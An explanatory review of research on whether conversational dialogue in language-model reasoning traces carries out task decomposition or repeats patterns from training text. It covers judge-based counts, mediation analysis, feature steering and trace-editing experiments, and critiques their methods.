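# Distinguishing learned task decomposition from memorised dialogue patterns in language models

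## Two explanations of dialogue in a model's reasoning

In recent years, developers have trained many language models to write out their working before they answer a hard question. This working, called the reasoning trace, often reads like a conversation, with proposed steps, objections, replies and "we" used throughout. Researchers disagree about whether this dialogue is a method for splitting a problem into smaller ones or a style of writing that the model picked up from conversations in its training text. The answer matters to anyone who reads a trace to learn how a model reached its conclusion, and to anyone who builds a team of models and treats their messages as evidence that they are dividing up the work.

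A small arithmetic puzzle shows the difficulty. In the game of Countdown, the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the example of reaching 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, with the solution (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Suppose that the player must use all four numbers, each of them once (otherwise 25 + 3 + 4 would do). A model might write the following trace, which is invented for illustration:

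> We need 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. What about 25 + 3 + 4? That makes 32. No, hold on, we left out the 30, and we have to use all four numbers. All right, can we get there by multiplying? 4 goes into 32 eight times, so we need 8 from 25, 30 and 3. Could we take 25 from 30? Yes, that leaves 5, and 5 + 3 is 8. Good, so (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

This trace contains a task decomposition, meaning that it splits a problem into smaller problems whose solutions combine to solve the whole. "Make 32 from four numbers" becomes "make 8 from three numbers", and multiplying the result by 4 gives 32. The 8 is a subgoal, an intermediate result on the way to the answer. The trace also contains a dialogue pattern, meaning text in the form of an exchange between speakers. Here the exchange consists of questions with answers and an objection with a reply.

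Task decomposition and dialogue can each occur without the other. The line "32 = 4 × 8, and 30 − 25 + 3 = 8" contains the same split without any dialogue. A trace could also fill a page with exchanges like "Shall we check that?" and "Yes, let's" without ever reaching an 8.

Dialogue can enter a model's reasoning at three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, which includes web pages, books and forum threads. The resulting base model can already continue a page in the style of people working on a sum together, because the corpus contains such pages. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further to reproduce chosen examples. If the worked puzzles in those examples use "we", the model will tend to use it too. In reward training (reinforcement learning), the model tries the same puzzle several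 times, a program checks whether each attempt reaches 32, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

Nobody prescribes the wording in this last stage, but words such as "we" can still become more common during reward training. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, saw conversational behaviour increase in a small model that they rewarded only for right answers and correct layout. Such an increase does not show that the wording helped, because training rewards a successful attempt as a whole. The step that found the 8 becomes more likely, and so may the "All right" in front of it. Gandhi and colleagues also point out that reward training can only amplify behaviour that turns up in successful attempts, so an earlier stage must already have made the behaviour at least possible.

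### Origin and function

On the strategy explanation, the model has learned to split the problem into parts, and it does so through the dialogue. The question "can we get there by multiplying?" leads to the 8, and the model would find the 8 less often without that question or an equivalent. On the recall explanation, the dialogue repeats the form of conversations in the training corpus. If the model finds the answer, it does so by other means: computation that does not appear in the text, a remembered solution, or trial and error.

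These explanations mix the question of where the dialogue pattern came from with the separate question of whether it helps to solve the problem. A trace might resemble human conversation because conversation is a good way to organise reasoning, or because the corpus contains so much conversation that a model would produce it anyway, and both could be true of the same trace.

Published claims disagree about where the dialogue comes from. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* holds that models rediscover social reasoning "through optimization pressure alone", which puts the source in reward training. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reward training at very large scale, describes traces full of "brain fart", "wing it" and "nailed it", and hypothesises that these phrases come from internet forums and other raw human thinking in the pretraining data. Neither claim settles what function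 the dialogue serves. According to *Ring-Zero*, the model uses "brain fart" to signal that it has detected an error, and a phrase learned from a forum can signal this as well as any other.

Origin and function can combine in four ways, which need to be distinguished because researchers often treat evidence about origin as evidence about function, and vice versa.

A pattern learned from text can still be useful. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown traces that a stronger model had written and that included backtracking (giving up a failing approach and trying another). Reward training then improved the small model substantially. When the fine-tuning examples contained empty or placeholder reasoning instead, the model scored roughly 30 to 35 per cent after reward training, about the same as with reward training alone. The backtracking is known to have come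 from the fine-tuning text, and it helped.

Text that a model has copied from its training data can also contribute nothing to its reasoning. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In one experiment they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After reward training, the word disappeared entirely and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent, so the model evidently did not need it. The result depends on the training recipe, though, because other reward-training runs multiplied the word's frequency in models that had already acquired it.

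*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* claims that models learn dialogue through reward training and that this dialogue helps them, but clean cases of both are hard to find. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models whose base models did not use the word "wait" and went directly into reward training. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still hardly ever wrote the word. The exception used it mostly to correct itself, and the researchers suspect that this habit was already latent in the base model. However, one word is a narrow sample of dialogue, and a model can question itself without writing "wait".

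The remaining combination is a pattern that reward training established and that fails on new problems. For example, if nearly all the training puzzles have solutions that end in a multiplication, reward training will favour traces that include the question "which of our numbers divides the target?", even if the base model seldom produced it. The question works very well on those puzzles, but it doesn't help when the task is to reach 37 from 30, 3 and 4, because none of the three divides 37 and the solution is to add them.

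A phrase may be useful even if researchers find its source in the training corpus, but its spread under reward doesn't show that it will help elsewhere.

### Grades of memorisation

The word "copied" is imprecise. Memorisation here means producing text or a solution because the same or very similar text was in the training data, and it is a matter of degree.

Memorisation in the strictest sense is word for word. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, continues with exactly the next 32. Many of these passages, such as software licences and liturgy, appear many times in the training corpus, but models also reproduce some that appear only a few times. The share of these rarer passages among all memorised passages grew with model size, from 4.49 per cent at 70 million parameters to 11.34 per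 cent at 12 billion. The solution to the puzzle above, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, has been in print since 2025, and Kim and colleagues print it again, so a recent model may have memorised it.

The next grade is the template, where the model keeps a fixed pattern and changes the details. Prashanth and colleagues call this reconstruction and study simple cases, such as a repeated phrase or a list of numbers that counts upwards. They observe that a model can reproduce such a passage perfectly even if it never occurred in training. A Countdown template might run "We need this from these. What about adding them? No, we left one out", with different numbers each time. A search of the corpus for the exact sentences would find nothing, even though the model had composed very little of the text itself.

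The loosest form of recall is a statistical habit, which their scheme does not cover. The model has learned only that "we" is frequent and objections tend to follow proposals when people work on problems together, and it is not drawing on any particular passage or template. This kind of recall is hard to distinguish from strategy, because a model's ability to add and multiply also consists of regularities learned from data. A habit of objecting after a doubtful step is a strategy if the objections come at the right moments. The recall explanation is therefore much easier to test in its strict forms than in its loose one.

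### When a test can separate the explanations

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observed behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, apply the term to groups of agents that settle on a shared word in a game. The agents may be forming a convention or reproducing training data about such games. Similarly, the invented trace could come from a model that uses dialogue to split up the puzzle or from one that presents a remembered answer as dialogue.

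A likelihood ratio expresses how far a given observation helps:

**L = P(behaviour | strategy) / P(behaviour | recall)**

L is the probability of seeing the behaviour if the strategy explanation is true, divided by its probability if the recall explanation is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the strategy explanation by L gives the updated odds. If L is 1, the observation doesn't change the odds, however striking it looks. The further L is from 1, in either direction, the more informative the test is.

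The figures in this example are made up, and each calculation starts from even odds between the two explanations. Suppose a model that uses dialogue as a strategy writes questions and objections on 90 per cent of hard puzzles, and a model that only repeats a form does so on 85 per cent, since people in the corpus also argue more over hard problems. Finding such dialogue in a trace gives L = 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, which raises the probability of the strategy explanation from 50 to 51 per cent. Now suppose the experimenter presents the puzzle with the same structure but in a format unlikely to be in the training text. The model still looks for the 8 with probability 0.60 under the strategy explanation and 0.10 under recall. If it does, L is 6 and the probability of the strategy explanation rises from 50 to 86 per cent. If it does not, L is 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44, and the probability falls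 to 31 per cent.

Reading a thousand traces would not fix the first test. The small advantages from each trace would multiply into a large one only if the traces were independent and the explanations really fixed the figures at 90 and 85 per cent. The explanations do not fix those figures, and the recall explanation is equally compatible with 90 per cent.

Kou and colleagues measured a related ratio by giving a model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recording whether it wrote "wait" next. Before reward training, the model did so after 47.1 per cent of the faulty beginnings and 19.9 per cent of the correct ones, a ratio of 2.4. After training, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent, a ratio of 2.9. This is evidence about the word's function, because an empty mannerism would not be more common after errors. It is not evidence about the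 word's origin, because people also write "wait" after mistakes and a model could have learned the connection from them.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts under four interventions. The last involves agents, which are models that act on a task and send one another messages. Results from the first, which removes words, need careful interpretation because removing a word does not necessarily remove its function. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) blocked "wait", "hmm", "we" and similar words in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, but the models could still check their work in other terms. The first-attempt accuracy of the larger of their two models rose from 63.7 to 66.0 per cent on a set of general reasoning tasks and fell from 91.2 to 89.5 per cent on school arithmetic.

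| Intervention | Prediction if the talk carries out the split | Prediction if the talk repeats a form from the corpus | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the dialogue | Accuracy falls, most of all on problems with several subgoals, unless the model makes the same split in other words | Accuracy stays about the same, or improves because the trace is less cluttered | Function |
| Change the corpus | With less conversation in the corpus, splitting survives if reward training can find it, perhaps without the talk | Dialogue becomes rarer or more common along with conversation in the corpus, with little effect on accuracy | Mainly origin |
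| Change the format | The model finds the corresponding subgoals in the new format | The talk stays fluent, but the subgoals are wrong or absent | Function |
| Cut agents off from one another | The group does worse where one agent needs another's result | The group does about as well as before, since the messages carried nothing that the agents needed | Function |

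## Counting dialogue in a reasoning trace

Researchers need to measure how much dialogue a trace contains before they can study what it does there. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to six models and used another model to count conversational features in the resulting traces. The problems come from six published test sets and cover logic, mathematics, graduate-level science, instruction following and puzzles about several agents.

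Two of the six are reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. The other four are instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests but not to reason at length: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and two Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. The most useful comparisons are R1 with V3 and QwQ with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, because the models in each pair started from the same base model. They share a size and a pretraining corpus, so any difference in dialogue between them must come at least partly from later training.

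### What the judge counts

The LLM judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, is given a trace and returns a count for each of four conversational behaviours. Question and answer is a question followed later by its answer. A perspective shift is a move to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach. Conflict of perspectives is disagreement with another perspective, correction of it or tension with it. Reconciliation is the combination of conflicting views into a coherent one.

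In the invented Countdown trace above, "What about 25 + 3 + 4? That makes 32" would count as question and answer. "No, hold on, we left out the 30" would count as conflict, and the turn to multiplication would count as a perspective shift. The trace contains no reconciliation because it drops the failed sum.

The judge also counts twelve social roles from a scheme that Robert Bales published in 1950 for coding discussions in small groups. Kim and colleagues combine them into four groups:

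- asking for information, opinions or suggestions
- giving information, opinions or suggestions
- positive roles (agreement, solidarity, release of tension)
- negative roles (disagreement, antagonism, tension)

The instructions for this second count describe the text as a "chain-of-thought or group interaction transcript", which may bias the judge towards finding interaction. They also tell it to return 0 for any absent role.

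### Differences between related models

Longer traces have more room for questions and objections, and some problems invite more of them than others. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate a regression for each behaviour:

**Y = β(model) + γ · log(length) + μ(problem) + constant + error**

Y is 1 if the trace shows the behaviour more than once and 0 otherwise. The term μ takes a separate value for each problem, so the regression compares models on the same problem. The coefficient β is the difference that remains between a reasoning model and its relative after adjustment for length. A β of 0.345 means that the adjusted share of traces with the behaviour is 34.5 percentage points higher for the reasoning model.

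| Behaviour or role | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.345 | 0.459 |
| Perspective shift | 0.213 | 0.378 |
| Conflict of perspectives | none listed | 0.293 |
| Reconciliation | 0.191 | 0.344 |
| Asking | 0.189 | 0.200 |
| Positive roles | 0.278 | 0.312 |
| Negative roles | 0.162 | 0.450 |

These differences are large, and with so many problems they are not due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for R1's question and answer, for example, runs from 0.328 to 0.361. The four instruction-tuned models all show little conversational behaviour, whatever their size. They mostly give information and opinions without asking for any.

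The missing conflict coefficient for R1 in the table matters because conflict is the behaviour that most resembles a debate. Kim and colleagues give a conflict coefficient for QwQ but not for R1, although the same sentence reports R1's three other differences as significant. The omission does not prove that the difference is zero, and R1's increase in negative roles, which include disagreement, suggests that something close to conflict did become more common. Still, the evidence that R1's traces contain more conflict than V3's is weaker than the evidence that they contain more questions.

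The adjustment for length is also less reliable than the narrow intervals suggest. It assumes that a given proportional increase in length has the same effect in every model, and the regression has to extrapolate if nearly all of one model's traces are longer than the other's. A rate per thousand tokens, which Kou and colleagues used for the word "wait", would be easier to interpret than the share of traces that pass a threshold of two.

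Kim and colleagues also measure whether opposite roles occur together. They divide the number of traces that contain both roles by the number that contain at least one of them. For asking and giving, this index is 0.222 higher in R1 than in V3 and 0.284 higher in QwQ than in its relative. The index adds little if nearly every trace gives information, because it is then close to the share of traces that ask for any and rises whenever that share does. For positive and negative roles, the reported increase in R1 is 0.189. This figure and its test statistic are the same as those reported for asking, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

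### Dialogue and difficulty

To see whether dialogue increases on harder problems, Kim and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways. Gemini-2.5-Pro rated each problem from 1 to 7, and they counted how many of the four instruction-tuned models got it wrong. The two measures agree moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.526. The error count is important because it doesn't rely on Gemini-2.5-Pro, which also judged the dialogue.

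On both measures, problems that elicit conversational behaviours and social roles from R1 are harder on average than problems that do not. The exceptions are giving information and giving opinions. R1 produces a lot of dialogue on graduate-level science and hard mathematics, but very little when evaluating a Boolean expression.

This comparison of averages does not appear to adjust for length. Hard problems tend to need longer working, which leaves more room for every behaviour on the list. The test sets also differ in subject. A chemistry question with an ambiguous compound name gives a solver something to argue about, unlike a Boolean expression. The traces do show more of these behaviours on harder problems, on average, but the association would be more informative if it held among problems of the same kind and traces of the same length.

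Even then, it would do little to separate strategy from recall, because both explanations predict more dialogue on hard problems.

### Counting voices

Kim and colleagues also used the judge to count the distinct perspectives in a trace. For each perspective, the judge filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire and wrote a short description of the perspective's expertise. It then assigned every part of the trace to one of the perspectives. The judge found five perspectives in R1's answer to a chemistry problem, including a "Critical Verifier" and an "Associative Expert", and seven in R1's attempt to reword the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". It found only one in each of V3's answers to the same two tasks.

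With the number of perspectives held constant, the voices within an R1 or QwQ trace also differ from one another more than those in traces from their instruction-tuned relatives. The gap is largest for neuroticism (0.567 for R1 and 0.825 for QwQ) and smaller for agreeableness (0.297 and 0.490). Only conscientiousness varies less. The voices' expertise is also more diverse, by 0.179 for R1 and 0.250 for QwQ.

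A personality score for part of a trace describes its wording. A passage that expresses doubt will score high on neuroticism, and one that finds faults will score low on agreeableness, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to two characters. Kim and colleagues write that their goal is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discourse among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discourse. They are less neutral about what the voices do, and argue that the conversational structure does not appear to be merely a matter of style.

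### How far the judge can be trusted

Kim and colleagues compared the judge's counts with those of a second model, GPT-5.2, and of a human rater. They report an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. They also compared counts of four problem-solving behaviours, reusing instructions from Gandhi and colleagues. These include verification, which is checking a result against the target, and backward chaining, which is working back from the target to the given numbers.

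| What the judge counts | Agreement with GPT-5.2 | Agreement with the human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.856 | 0.634 |
| Perspective shift | 0.849 | 0.737 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 0.912 | 0.864 |
| Reconciliation | 0.804 | 0.664 |
| Asking | 0.939 | 0.836 |
| Giving | 0.864 | 0.666 |
| Positive roles | 0.939 | 0.870 |
| Negative roles | 0.838 | 0.779 |
| Verification | 0.995 | 0.981 |
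| Backtracking | 0.829 | 0.921 |
| Subgoal setting | 0.810 | 0.559 |
| Backward chaining | 0.756 | 0.578 |

The agreement is high enough to rule out arbitrary counting. However, the two models agree with each other more than the judge agrees with the human in every row except backtracking. Language models may read traces in a way that people do not, so a second model is a weaker check than a second person. Subgoal setting, the count closest to task decomposition, has the lowest human agreement. The judge is therefore much better at recognising that a trace contains an objection than that it splits a problem into parts. The figures for the problem-solving behaviours also come from only 80 traces, 50 of which a small model produced during reward training.

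To check how well the judge identified voices, Kim and colleagues used transcripts of 1,196 public debates with between two and eight participants. They removed the speakers' names, merged each debate into a single block of text and asked the judge to recover the speakers. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers, 76 per cent with three and 69 per cent with four. Weighting the debates to match the numbers of perspectives that the judge found in the models' traces gives an accuracy of 73 per cent. The diversity of expertise that the judge inferred had a correlation of 0.55 with the diversity in the speakers' biographies. Kim and colleagues describe no comparable check on the personality scores.

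Every debate in the collection has at least two speakers, so the debates show that the judge can separate several speakers but not how often it finds several when there is only one. That error rate is the one that matters for a reasoning trace, because the number of voices is what is in dispute. The judge sometimes answers "one", as it did for V3, but V3's traces contain few objections or changes of mind. A harder test would use text in which one person argues with himself, such as a transcript of a mathematician thinking aloud or an essay that raises objections to its own thesis. If the judge found three speakers in such an essay, finding three in a trace would be weak evidence that the trace has more than one voice.

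One of the published examples suggests that the attribution can be unstable. In R1's rewording task, a passage of about seventeen sentences appears twice in the annotated trace, almost word for word. It is not clear whether the model repeated itself or the judge duplicated the text. The judge divides the first copy among five perspectives, so that one proposes "I threw my hatred into the fire" and another replies that this "might be too plain". It assigns the whole second copy to a single perspective. The counts of behaviours differ less, with 4 conflicts in the first copy and 5 in the second, and 2 question-and-answer pairs in each. A single example is weak evidence about the average trace, but it suggests that the counts of behaviours are more reliable than the counts of voices.

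### Labels that overlap

Another difficulty is that the conversational and problem-solving labels often apply to the same words. The judge's instructions give "Wait, that can't be right" as an example of conflict between perspectives. In a Countdown trace, that sentence would usually accompany a check of a result against the target, which counts as verification. If the model then tries something else, the judge may also count backtracking and a perspective shift.

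In one of the clear cases in the annotated traces, R1 is rewording the sentence about hatred and rejects its own proposal with "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original." The judge scores this remark and the short sentence after it as one instance each of conflict, disagreement, verification and backtracking. In a Countdown trace from a small model partway through reward training, the model lists four sums and notes after each that the result is not 14. The judge scores this list as four conflicts, four perspective shifts, four question-and-answer pairs and four verifications, though a reader might see only one person working through a list. The judge can also respond to subject matter instead of interaction. For example, it scores the candidate rewording "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze" as antagonism.

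Overlap of this kind produces a correlation even if conversation and problem-solving have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that each trace contains S sentences that count both as conflict and as verification, c sentences that count only as conflict and v that count only as verification. The judge then reports S + c conflicts and S + v verifications. If S, c and v vary independently from trace to trace, the correlation between the two totals is

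**r = Var(S) / √[(Var(S) + Var(c)) · (Var(S) + Var(v))]**

With equal variances, r is 0.5. The judge's counts would show a substantial association between dialogue and checking, entirely because the same sentences were counted twice.

Researchers could reduce the problem by labelling conversational form separately from reasoning steps such as checking. They could count exchanges that check nothing, such as "Shall we go on? Yes, let's", and checks written as plain statements, such as "25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but 30 is unused". If traces with more of these exchanges also contained more of these checks, the association could not be a product of the labels. Researchers could also rewrite a trace as a monologue with the same steps and have the judge count again. The verification count should stay the same and the conversational counts should fall.

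### The mediation model

Kim and colleagues go beyond counting in one respect. They estimate how much of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy passes through dialogue, using a mediation model, which divides the effect of one variable on another among the routes by which it might travel. Let R be 1 for R1 or QwQ and 0 for an instruction-tuned model, let S₁ to S₈ be the eight conversational and social counts, and let C₁ to C₄ be the problem-solving counts. Without the error terms, the equations are:

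**Accuracy = β·R + Σ δₖSₖ + Σ θⱼCⱼ + length**

**Sₖ = λₖR**

**Cⱼ = φⱼR + Σ ψⱼₖSₖ**

The effect through dialogue alone is the sum of the products λₖδₖ, where λₖ is how much more of behaviour k the reasoning models show and δₖ is how strongly that behaviour is associated with right answers. The effect through problem-solving alone is the sum of the products φⱼθⱼ. A third path runs from the reasoning models to dialogue, then to problem-solving, then to accuracy.

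The reported total effect is 0.26, or 26 percentage points of accuracy. Dialogue alone accounts for 0.07, dialogue acting through problem-solving for 0.01, and problem-solving alone for an amount that Kim and colleagues cannot distinguish from zero. The direct effect, which passes through none of the counts, is 0.06. These parts add up to about 0.14, but by the paper's definition they should equal the total. The rest may run through trace length, which appears in the accuracy equation, but Kim and colleagues do not say so.

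Different versions of the work by Kim and colleagues give different figures for the share of the advantage due to dialogue. The abstract on Google's research site puts it at over 60 per cent. The full paper of January 2026 gives "more than 20%" in the caption to the mediation results and no percentage in its abstract. The abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML has no percentage either. The figures here follow the full paper, because it sets out the method and because Google's abstract also describes the training experiments differently, so it probably belongs to another draft. The share also depends heavily on the denominator. The two routes through dialogue add up to 0.08, which is about 31 per cent of the reported total of 0.26 but 57 per cent of the sum of the parts that the paper lists.

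Neither percentage measures a causal effect. The mediation model treats δ as the effect of dialogue on accuracy, but nobody assigned dialogue to traces at random. Suppose reward training made R1 better at noticing its own mistakes, through computation that does not appear in the text. R1 would then give more right answers, and it would also write "wait" more often, as people do when they notice a mistake. The mediation model would attribute the improvement to the word, because its equations represent the ability to notice mistakes only through the counts.

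The overlapping labels are a further problem, because a regression cannot reliably separate the effects of two counts that contain many of the same sentences. This may be why problem-solving alone appears to contribute nothing, which is strange given that Gandhi and colleagues improved a model by teaching it to backtrack. The comparison is also broader than the one between related models. It sets R1 and QwQ against all four instruction-tuned models, including a Llama with 8 billion parameters, so some of the 0.26 is probably due to size.

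The contribution of 0.07 could be too low as well as too high. The equations contain no term for the individual problem, and hard problems produce both more dialogue and more wrong answers, which would make dialogue look less helpful than it is.

The counts show that the dialogue pattern exists, is much more common in R1 and QwQ than in their closest relatives, and accompanies difficult problems. Because they compare only finished models, they don't show whether later training created the pattern or strengthened one that the base model had already learned from its corpus. They also don't show whether the model needs the dialogue to reach the answer. Testing that requires altering the dialogue and seeing whether the answer changes, as Kim and colleagues also did by steering a model towards expressions of surprise.

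## Changing the dialogue to see whether the answer changes

Researchers have altered dialogue by steering a model while it writes and by editing the text of traces. A more direct test is to look for subgoals inside the network, without using the text.

### Steering a marker of surprise

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activations, and revises the list layer by layer before it predicts the next token. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the whole list as a sum of directions from a large stock, with only a few of them in use for any one token. These directions are called features, and researchers find out what a feature responds to by reading passages in which it is active. They can then steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations at every token:

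**h′ = h + s · d**

Here h is the original list, d is the direction and s is the strength. A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it.

Kim and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small relative of R1. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features at the model's fifteenth layer. For each feature, they sampled about 50 passages of ordinary text and had a language model decide which were conversational. They kept features that had more than half their passages judged conversational and that tended to be active in the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they chose feature 30939, which responds to words like "Oh!" when speakers take turns. About 66 per cent of its passages were conversational, a higher share than 99 per cent of the other features had.

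On 1,024 Countdown puzzles, the unsteered model was right 27.1 per cent of the time. Strengthening the feature (s = 10) raised this to 54.8 per cent, and weakening it (s = −10) lowered it to 23.8 per cent. Steering at 15 in either direction reduced accuracy, so Kim and colleagues left those strengths out.

This is better evidence about function than any count of dialogue. The experimenters set s themselves, so a hidden ability of the model can't explain why some traces had more of the feature than others. But it is still unclear which of the resulting changes produced the right answers.

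Strong steering in almost any direction might have some effect, so Kim and colleagues also steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 puzzles. Feature 30939 produced a much larger gain than either group. The average gain was 4.2 percentage points higher for the conversational features than for the non-conversational ones (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 6.8).

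The comparison makes it unlikely that any disturbance would double the model's accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that conversation matters. In this part of the experiment, "conversational" only meant above the average for all features. The conversational features also had to be active near the start of a sentence, and the description of the other group includes no such condition. A feature that helps to open sentences may lead the model to try new approaches whether or not the text resembles a conversation, and that alone could account for 4.2 points. Sixteen puzzles are also too few to judge a single feature. At 27 per cent accuracy the standard error is about 11 points, so some non-conversational features might work as well as feature 30939 without the results showing it.

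### More dialogue or more attempts

Countdown favours persistence. A solver can check every result against the target, so one who keeps proposing sums will succeed more often than one who stops early. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose an unsteered trace counts as one attempt, with a 27.1 per cent chance of success. If attempts were independent, two would solve a puzzle 46.9 per cent of the time, and two and a half would solve it 54.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly the steered accuracy. Real attempts are not independent, because the model fails some puzzles every time, so matching the steered accuracy would take more than two and a half attempts. Still, the marker could double accuracy merely by making the model try again.

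The judge's counts are consistent with this. The table gives the change in each count per trace when Kim and colleagues strengthened or weakened the feature. They adjusted the four conversational counts for trace length, but not the four problem-solving counts.

| Measure | Feature strengthened | Feature weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percentage points) | +27.7 | −3.3 |
| Question and answer | +2.20 | −0.83 |
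| Perspective shift | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 |
| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 |
| Subgoal setting | +0.62 | −0.17 |
| Backward chaining | +0.81 | −0.35 |

Weakening reduced conflict by more than strengthening increased it, but hardly reduced accuracy, so the amount of disagreement in a trace cannot by itself explain the gain in accuracy. Verification changed by far the most, rising by nearly six checks per trace. In Countdown, a check against the target usually marks the end of an attempt.

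The published traces show the same thing. In one puzzle, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The unsteered model makes a single pass, uses numbers it was not given (2.5, 1.5 and 3) and gets the puzzle wrong. The steered model tries one combination after another, rejects several because they need a number that isn't available, and eventually reaches (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. It had worked out 46 + 54 = 100 and 77 − 52 = 25 long before it combined them.

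The accuracy comparison does not appear to control for length. Kim and colleagues describe adjusting the conversational counts for length, but they describe adjusting the accuracy differences between steering conditions only for the individual puzzle. Adding length to the regression would not solve this well, because steering changes the length and the adjustment might remove part of its real effect. It would be better to give both models the same number of tokens and let the unsteered one start again whenever it finishes early with a wrong sum. If the unsteered model then reached about 55 per cent accuracy, the marker would have done little more than keep the model trying.

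A model that writes "Oh, wait" and tries again is doing something useful, but trial and error is different from task decomposition. The evidence that steering increased decomposition is the rise of 0.62 in subgoal setting, the label on which the judge and the human rater agreed least. A mediation model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the steering results attributes 0.066 of the gain to the four problem-solving behaviours together and 0.228 to a direct path. The direct path covers everything the mediation model leaves out, including any extra attempts the judge did not count.

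The added direction also affects all the later computation at that token, not only the wording, so it could improve the search and produce the "Oh!" as a by-product. An experimenter could test this by having the unsteered model continue from the first half of a steered trace. If the words themselves cause the improvement, they should also help the unsteered model. Steering the model while blocking the surprised words would test whether steering helps without them.

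The experiment provides almost no evidence about how the model came to connect "Oh, wait" with a new attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B is a distilled model, which means its developers fine-tuned a Llama model to imitate traces written by R1. If a new attempt often follows "Oh, wait" in those traces, the smaller model could have learned the connection by copying them. Its response to steering therefore cannot show that reward training produced the connection, or that R1 would respond the same way.

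### Separating the voices from the steps

Steering changes the voices and the steps together, but editing the text can change one without the other. In the earlier Countdown puzzle, the exchange "Can we get there by multiplying? Yes, 4 goes into 32 eight times, so what makes 8?" can be rewritten without voices as "32 = 4 × 8. Remaining: make 8." Another version keeps the voices but uses the wrong steps, taken from a different puzzle: "Can we get there by multiplying? Yes, 5 goes into 45 nine times, so what makes 9?" Removing the voices from that version gives a fourth.

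The experimenter gives a model one of the four versions as the beginning of its trace and lets it finish. The puzzles need several subgoals, with some left to find after the edited part. Otherwise the edited text would already contain all the subgoals, and the voices could make no difference. The useful comparison is between the effect of the voices when the steps are sound and their effect when the steps are not.

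| Role of the dialogue | Removing the voices from sound steps | Removing the voices from scrambled steps |
|---|---|---|
| It organises the split | Accuracy falls | Little change, because there is no sound split to organise |
| It is a style of writing | Little change | Little change |
| It prompts further attempts | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls by a similar amount |

The contrast would be less sharp in practice, because an objection can also catch a scrambled step. But unlike the steering experiment, this design can distinguish decomposition from mere persistence.

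The closest published work edits the traces a model learns from, not the trace it is writing. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct mathematics traces generated by an early version of QwQ-32B and altered them in several ways. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered set and measured its average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

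| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy (per cent) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | – |
| Intact | 66.3 | All |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 | About two thirds |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 | About three quarters |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | None |
| All steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5 | None, and worse than no fine-tuning |

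Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The difference between shuffling and the milder changes is large enough to support the claim about structure. The effect of removing the words is harder to judge. It reduced the gain by a third, which is not obviously minor, but the score was lower with a fifth of the words removed (62.3 per cent) than with half removed (65.9), so the differences are probably mostly noise. One of the four test sets, a 2024 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points.

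The model trained on shuffled traces also clearly reproduced a dialogue pattern without its function. More than 92 per cent of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. It used such words even more often than the model trained on intact traces, but it solved no more problems than before fine-tuning.

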